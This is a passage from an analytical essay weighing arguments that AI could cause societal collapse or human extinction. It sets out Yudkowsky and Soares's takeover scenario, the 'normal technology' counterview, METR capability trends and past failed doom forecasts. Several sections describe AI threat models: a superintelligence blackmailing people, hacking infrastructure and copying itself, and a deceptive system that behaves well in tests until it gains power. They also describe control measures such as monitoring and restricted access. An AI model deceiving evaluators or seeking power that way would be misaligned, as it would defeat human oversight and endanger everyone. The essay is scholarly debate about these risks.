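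Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks, and that experts disagree widely about future systems. They also noted that the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents now handle much longer tasks than those described in the assessment, so its point about long tasks is out of date.

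The Sienickis express the problem as a gap, G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and what people can detect and stop. Nobody can calculate G, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. Still, the formula implies that AI needn't surpass humans at everything to become hard to control, and that better oversight reduces the danger even if AI keeps improving.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

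Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, make the most uncompromising case about loss of control in their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a sentence that Lawfare quotes, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They limit this claim to such techniques and, as Adler points out in a review of the book, don't believe that making a superintelligence safe is impossible in principle.

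Their first premise is that somebody can build one. No law of physics keeps silicon inferior to brains, and several rich companies are trying.

Next, they argue that developers grow AI systems and don't really design them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model starts as billions of random numbers, which an automated process adjusts slightly, billions of times over, to make correct outputs more likely. The finished model is useful, but nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation.

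Developers won't get the goals they train for. Evolution led people to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. Similarly, training rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, but it could leave the model with an odd drive that led to approval during training and no longer does later. For example, a more powerful system might find that drugging people was the best way to make them express happiness.

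Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence with strange goals would be deadly even without ill will, because it would use the world's resources for its own ends. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, and few of them dislike orangutans.

The last premise is that humanity would lose. A superintelligence could pay or blackmail people to act for it, break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually control robots. It could also copy itself and work without rest. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say how it would win, but they compare it to the chess program Stockfish, which will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. People would not get a second attempt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the argument into four claims that must all be true, one of which is that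 the failure would be irreversible because misalignment would stay hidden until people had lost control.

The premises about training have the best support, since developers often find behaviour they didn't intend. But showing that an AI's goals will be imperfect is far from showing that they will be lethal. Developers can inspect and retrain their systems to some extent, while evolution had no foresight and could do neither. The sucralose example shows that a drive can drift from its original purpose, but people who like sweeteners still eat real food, so some of that purpose survives. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who agrees with about half of the case, concludes that the book proves much less than it claims.

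Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* instead finds the premise about power the weakest, because people could keep control much more easily than the book allows. The chess comparison does little to answer this objection. Stockfish wins from an equal position under fixed rules, but it would lose to an ordinary player if it had only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces. Whether a superintelligence would win likewise depends on what it controls at the start, so its access and permissions matter a great deal. Losing to it might also mean subjection or ruin that many people survive.

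### Who inside the companies shares the worry

Company leaders have expressed similar fears for years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he joined the AI race because it would go ahead without him. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that criminals could use AI to make bioweapons and that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

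In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball quotes his post on X saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger also thinks current risks are low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

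Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), reports that he thinks nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, but that a figure of only 1 per cent would be foolish. He once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it may be ten or less. Asked how it might happen, he mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses.

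A month later Hinton gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent over the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything and only wanted people to see that the risk was serious. He argued that nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning.

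All this is good evidence that people who see the newest systems first are sincerely afraid of them, but weaker evidence that they are right. Whether a dangerous model could break a society also depends on epidemics, power grids and emergency government, and knowing how a model behaves doesn't make someone an expert on any of these.

### How would everyone die?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Coxon on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, though he complains that such talk has made those companies richer. His main objection is that he has never seen anyone explain carefully how AI would cause the death of every human being, even if machines were superintelligent, trying to take over,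 and impossible to unplug. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of extinction unconvincing. He also thinks that people who predict extinction underrate humanity and know little about war.

This is a strong objection to predictions of extinction. People live on remote islands, in the Arctic and aboard submarines, and a disaster that killed billions could miss some of them. The Sienickis similarly hold that anyone who predicts extinction must show why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody should expect to foresee a superior opponent's methods. That is reasonable up to a point, but an appeal to methods nobody can imagine would support almost any prediction.

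The objection is much weaker against collapse, which most people could survive, and Marcus takes disasters on that scale seriously. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, a 2023 news agency story, he imagines people using AI to cause chaos in the markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the quarrel escalating to nuclear war. In October 2026 he predicted that AI would lead to deaths. He also argued that the White House was leaving infrastructure vulnerable by letting AI companies regulate themselves, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

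A milder version of Marcus's question still applies. Anyone who predicts a sudden collapse has to explain why electricity, food supplies and government would stay broken after the attack or failure ended. Most sudden scenarios offer little explanation of this, just as the gradual ones are vague about the rate of repair.

### Disasters that societies survived

History gives some reason to think that repair would succeed. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, but most states and cities outlasted it, as they had the Black Death. The Second World War killed more than 70 million and left Germany and Japan in ruins, yet West Germany and Japan were rich industrial countries within a generation. Grey and Segerie count the Black Death and the 1918 influenza among catastrophes that allow for recovery. They think a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers is extremely improbable,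 though a shorter collapse could still count as a societal collapse.

These precedents offer only limited reassurance. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" only for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The influenza of 1918 killed roughly 3 to 6 per cent, and the Second World War between 3 and 4 per cent. The Black Death may have killed more than a tenth, but it struck farming societies in which most families grew their own food. West Germany and Japan also had help from the United States, which the war had made richer. If a failure hit every continent in the same month, no undamaged country would be left to help the others.

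Past disasters are also a better guide to some routes to collapse than to others. An engineered disease would resemble earlier epidemics in many ways, even if it were worse. But if people lost control of AI systems, the systems that caused the damage might keep obstructing repairs. The closest parallel is war, in which enemies bomb repaired railways again. Societies have kept working for years under such attacks, but most wars end in a surrender or a settlement, and a misaligned system might have no reason to accept either.

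## The case that AI is an ordinary technology to which societies adapt

Both routes to collapse depend on how fast AI spreads and how much people let it control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton University, expect it to spread slowly and stay under human control. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually and through decisions that people made.

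The essay is partly a prediction and partly advice. Some of its reassurance therefore holds only if people take the advice.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that arguments about AI often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. Invention can be very fast, but most of AI's benefits and harms come when people use it, so the slower stages determine how quickly those effects appear.

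Electricity is the main precedent for this view. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that could not help a doctor who hadn't spotted the disease. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could lose practice games without hurting anyone, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

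User numbers can exaggerate AI's effects. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. In medicine, too, adopting AI has not always brought the change that was predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and a 2025 article in Prospect reports that it employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

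If adoption is this slow, people have time to repair the damage that could gradually lead to collapse. But they have to use that time, and slow damage is easier to miss.

### Power, control and defence

People who warn about loss of control usually reason that greater capability brings greater power, and that greater power leads to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, must grow with them. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They expect AI alone to far outperform people using AI in only a few tasks, mainly those that depend on speed, such as chess.

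Yudkowsky and Soares fear that nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from getting dangerous power, using methods that engineers already know. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it for odd behaviour, and give it access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers can halt a system automatically, much as a five-second pause in trading helped end the crash of May 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewers would soon approve everything, or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

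Defenders can use AI too. The owner of a computer system can search the whole system for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds one. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software.

All this would keep failures small, which would make a sudden collapse less likely. But a firm has to choose to limit its AI's access, and it may get more work out of a system with fewer limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That is true of frequent errors, but the risk of a very rare disaster wouldn't show up in a firm's accounts until the disaster happened.

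### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the companies that build and use AI to prevent accidents, with regulators stepping in where market pressure is too weak. They admit that this could fail if one company became too large. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and its owner's later bankruptcy would not undo the damage. They take this as a reason to prevent such concentration.

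Arms races are an old problem in industry. American meatpackers, garment makers and steamboat operators neglected safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo, which has been cautious, has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is a less encouraging case, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It is hard to prove that a particular company's feed caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act.

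They see less reason for a race between countries, because a country that uses unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They point out that nuclear power never set off an arms race the way nuclear weapons did. But they leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap in any argument about collapse, since governments at war have the strongest reasons to take risks, and much of the harm they cause falls on other countries.

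In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can train models to refuse every harmful request. When a model is asked to help write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. They put more trust in defences that work whoever wrote the email, such as filters and secure browsers. They would restrict dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons.

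Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the four risks. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. They answer that nobody would give such a system that much access. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before they trusted it with anything important.

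Trials work well against a system that misbehaves openly, but a deceptive system might behave well in every trial until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI. But successful trials are less reassuring if the model can recognise a test.

They worry more about the slower harms, including inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They compare this concern to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but blame ordinary commerce more than attackers and think the harms are unlikely to be existential. But they don't say whether these harms could add up to a societal collapse, which would take much less damage than an existential catastrophe. The ordinary-technology view is therefore a much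 stronger answer to predictions of an AI takeover than to predictions of gradual collapse.

### Resilience or restriction

The two views of AI can lead to opposite policies. If a superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, where governments can watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. It includes licences for building models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

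They reject restricting access to capable models for two main reasons. First, restrictions would be very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. Second, restriction makes society more fragile. If most services relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect them all, as it could if ten electricity companies shared a single AI model. If a restricted model leaked, a country that had counted on the restriction would have few other defences.

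Resilience means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor would support the press and workers, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI.

They concede that spreading AI widely, including through open models, prevents a few companies from controlling it but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would still go ahead, cautiously, and be ready to change course. Being ready to change course is a weak safeguard for open models in particular, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

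### Fast adopters and lone attackers

The economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and some readers accept only one. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), for instance, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but he does not agree that its dangers look normal.

The AI Futures Project disputes both. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to adopt sepsis tools, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that surveys of doctors include routine uses such as transcribing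 notes. In one survey, only about 12 per cent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the average doctor will adopt AI slowly, but that wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and a few of them could do enormous damage while most hospitals still ran old software.

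The AI Futures Project also doubts that monitoring and restricted access would work against a much more capable system, though it accepts them as a temporary measure. It compares the problem to espionage, where ordinary security keeps out criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a rival agency also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

Biological weapons expose a different weakness in the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the most direct recent reply, points out that a person could use AI to make a pathogen without the AI acting on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that slow adoption by companies would not prevent this. They rely instead on the practical obstacles to making a weapon, which governments could increase. This plan is sensible, but they also think governments invest far too little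 in preventing pandemics, and governments have mostly not carried the plan out.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes the claim that people with AI will keep up with AI alone. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, arguing that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013 the human partner contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to chess's dependence on speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that speed was not the obstacle in predicting protein structures, where human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90.

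People might also give up control voluntarily. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points to an interview in which Narayanan appears to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would still be formally in charge, but this arrangement is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

### How the essay's own predictions have fared

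As a test of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks. They also suggested watching how quickly people adopt new uses of AI.

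*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions are already failing. When it was published, models forecast better than the typical member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 per cent. The reply estimated that models would close that gap in about a year at recent rates of progress, and cited a Forecasting Research Institute projection that they would do so by mid-2027. Even then, refuting the prediction about forecasting would require AI to do meaningfully better than trained teams, not just match them.

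On persuasion, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests in which the people being persuaded had little or nothing to lose. The study therefore doesn't settle their narrower prediction about self-interest. The paper also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are grave, but they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator.

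### Capability and practical use in late 2026

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported lengths of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

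The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, though even 12 hours would be a large advance on one hour.

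The ordinary-technology view is compatible with rapid progress of this kind, because it predicts a gap between what AI can do in tests and what people get from it. There is good evidence of such a gap. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so train the model automatically. Models do worse when the work requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Kapoor said this result did not surprise him.

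Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In October the best two scored 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 82 per cent. Even so, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

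The gap also appears in software, the field where AI helps most. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor observed that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, while its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that AI now writes much of the code at some companies, including about 90 per cent of the programming tool Claude Code. That figure measures code written, not useful software released, and people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. If some of the gain disappears even in software, more will probably disappear in hospitals and courts.

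That supports Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs and economic growth, but is much less relevant to attacks. A criminal who uses AI to write harmful code needs no customers. Attackers can also fail many times if one attempt works, so the low success rate is less of a barrier to them than to a power company, which can't hand its grid to a system that fails half the time.

### A sceptical case that has aged badly

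Some sceptics also doubt that AI will become so capable. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi looked for evidence of the steps to catastrophe described in *AI 2027* and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and found none. AI systems that tried to improve themselves soon stopped making progress, and people had devised every major advance in AI design. Research spending had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, yet yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

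Parts of this case were weak from the start. Gains on MMLU had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100 per cent. El Louadi also presents a smooth line of "observed" progress as proof that there has been no sudden acceleration. The line is calculated from growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so it could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had occurred.

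Later results have weakened the rest. METR's doubling time, which was seven months from 2019 to 2025, is now about half that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. AI systems have since proved more famous conjectures. These results are hard to reconcile with El Louadi's picture of models as narrow statistical products, though they don't refute the narrower claim about who designs AI.

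Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This is a step towards the runaway self-improvement that El Louadi was looking for, but people still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on AI staying weak, because many of the limits they describe lie outside the technology. But they acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

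### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The article uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

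The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. Both groups thought that AI would probably still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but they underestimated its progress, at least in mathematics.

The two camps largely agree on what to do now. Kapoor and colleagues say that nobody has solved alignment, and that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Withholding that control would reduce the danger of a sudden collapse whichever camp is right, because even a badly misaligned AI can do little without access to such systems.

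Both camps also fear rapid progress that a company keeps secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard such progress is to rule out. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR published its main conclusions about the risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

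## The case from past predictions of doom that failed

Anyone can look up how earlier warnings of disaster turned out, while outsiders can't check much of the evidence about the newest AI systems. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James A. Lewis treats the fear of AI as one more in a long line of scares that came to nothing. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, for example, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, but Lewis puts the deaths from Covid-19 at 7 million over three years.

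The list is weaker than it looks. Seven million is roughly the number of Covid deaths that governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows. Lewis also includes the zombie apocalypse, which no serious forecaster predicted. And he makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts as a real existential threat, so by his own account at least one famous alarm about a technology was sound.

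Ben Landau-Taylor gives a longer and more careful history in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 the fear was widespread. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war began seven years later and killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, but European civilisation survived it, as it had survived the Thirty Years' War, which killed roughly the same share with pikes and muskets.

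Other fears followed: radioactive fallout in the 1950s, overpopulation from 1968, exhausted resources and pollution from 1972, nuclear winter in the 1980s, then global warming, and now AI. Landau-Taylor counts the nuclear fears as failed predictions, but Lewis doesn't. We can't tell from history who is right, because the forecasts were about what a large nuclear war would do, and no such war has happened.

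### How such fears rise and fade

Landau-Taylor thinks that popular fears of this kind develop in much the same way. They begin when intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and the intellectuals are usually right about that. For example, enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the planet, would kill everyone outside a shelter.

Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. The assumptions are looser at this stage, though careful writers label them as such. Landau-Taylor's example from AI is *AI 2027*, which needed a clarification that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the qualifications, and many people come to believe it. They wait 20 or 30 years for the apocalypse, and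 when it doesn't come, most of them lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

If AI follows this timetable, the fear that spread after ChatGPT's release in 2022 should fade some time between 2042 and 2052. But the stages describe how a belief spreads, and true beliefs can spread in the same way. Interest can also fade because the danger has shrunk. Landau-Taylor attributes the decline of nuclear fear mostly to the end of the Cold War and of the campaigns for disarmament. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He accepts that technology grows more destructive over time, and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He mainly objects that forecasters jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

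A warning can fail to come true because it was mistaken or because people acted on it. Warnings about famine, the year-2000 computer bug and the ozone layer did not all fail for the same reason, but a simple list of unfulfilled predictions would count all three as failures.

### The famines of the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. He and his wife Anne had written the first draft in about three weeks. Reason's obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), quotes the prologue, in which Ehrlich predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that no crash programme could prevent it. In 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

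Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites a count by the economist Stephen Devereux of four to five million famine deaths in the 1970s. Even if Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, his prediction was too high by a factor of at least 40. War rather than overpopulation caused most of the deaths. About one person in four was hungry when Ehrlich's book appeared, compared with about one in ten half a century later, when the population was more than twice as large.

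The longer trend also went against him. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives about 130 million deaths in great famines between 1870 and 1970, or about 1.3 million a year, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, or about 170,000 a year. The improvement may not last, since famine killed as many people in the latest five years of the data as in all of 1990–2000.

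Ehrlich later defended his accounts of future famines as "scenarios", and the book does call them "just possibilities, not predictions". But the prologue presents mass famine as certain. *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away*, a more sympathetic obituary, objects that famine did recur and has affected hundreds of millions of people in recent decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hunger has ended, but Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would die.

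The best evidence that people averted the disaster is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through poorer countries. In *Two blades of grass*, Gollin, Worm Hansen and Wingender estimate that the new varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have reduced developing countries' income per person by 17 per cent by 2010 and left them with 223 million more people, because higher yields slowed population growth. Even this favourable estimate implies that the world without the new crops would have been poorer and more crowded, rather than suffering the mass starvation Ehrlich predicted.

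Glenn Davis Stone, an environmental scientist, doubts that the new crops increased India's food supply at all. In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), he argues that India imported wheat in the 1960s because its government had favoured heavy industry and export crops such as jute. After 1967 the government paid farmers more for wheat, so they grew more wheat and less of other crops. Total food grain production only returned to its earlier growth rate, while the fertiliser needed for each tonne of food rose from 8 kilograms in 1965 to 44 in 1980. If Stone is right, India was never close to the famine that Ehrlich expected.

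Ehrlich's warning didn't produce the new crops, whoever is right about their effect, because India began distributing the new wheat the year before his book came out. The main response to the wider alarm about population was birth control, often by force. India sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone. Birth control can't explain why the 1970s passed without mass starvation, since preventing births in 1976 would have reduced demand for food very little by 1980.

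Ehrlich's basic mistake was to treat famine as simply too many people and too little food. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes the fall in famine deaths partly to higher yields, but also to trade, rising incomes, democracy and fewer wars. For example, similar weather caused famines in northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s. The first killed 9 to 13 million people, but the second killed about half a million, largely because better transport let relief arrive in time.

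### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, drew attention to the problem in 1993 with an article that Computerworld magazine headlined "Doomsday 2000", as he recalls in an oral history from Columbia Engineering. The most frightening predictions were that if enough "embedded" chips in lifts, power stations and aircraft failed at midnight on 31 December 1999, failures might spread between systems until modern life stopped.

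American government and business spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K computer bug, and estimates of worldwide spending go up to $500 billion. No country suffered a serious breakdown when the new year came, though there were late Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards, trouble with a spy satellite and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

The people in charge of the Y2K repairs concluded that they had worked. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), backed by the United Nations and the World Bank, claimed that without the repairs the bug would have seriously disrupted finance, health care and government. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also judged the money well spent in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), but acknowledged that the forecast for embedded chips had been badly wrong. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the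 chips to fail, but a year later tests pointed to 0.001 per cent.

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at countries and organisations that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from the country. Italy had hardly any trouble, and neither did the many schools and small firms that had ignored the problem. Even The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, which defends the repairs, acknowledges that South Korea and Russia also did little and avoided serious trouble. If the repairs had prevented a collapse, the countries and organisations that did little should have suffered one.

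The Cooperation Center answers that latecomers benefited from other people's work. Fixing a line of code cost a dollar or two in 1996 and only a few cents by the end, and the early starters had already found out which kinds of equipment were at risk. This explains part of the pattern, but cheaper tools are unlikely to account for all of it. The Center's own spending index, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, runs from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a 159-fold difference.

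The Y2K bug was real. In surveys before the new year, over 70 per cent of American companies said it had already caused them failures. The public noticed almost none of these. Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed fixing in advance, but argues that everyone else could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Returning to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin notes that nobody ever seriously studied the costs and benefits, and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

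Timely repairs probably prevented some expensive Year 2000 computer failures, but the prediction of collapse was wrong from the start. By March 1999 the Senate committee no longer believed it. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported that the senators expected "a bump in the road" for Americans, though they still feared worse abroad. Donella Meadows, who had co-written *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book behind the fears about resources and pollution, thought the scare had revealed how little people trusted the resilience of the industrial economy. Some of her friends had begun to think the economy might be less fragile than they had feared. One analyst attributed its resilience to the layers of backup people have built up because small failures happen all the time.

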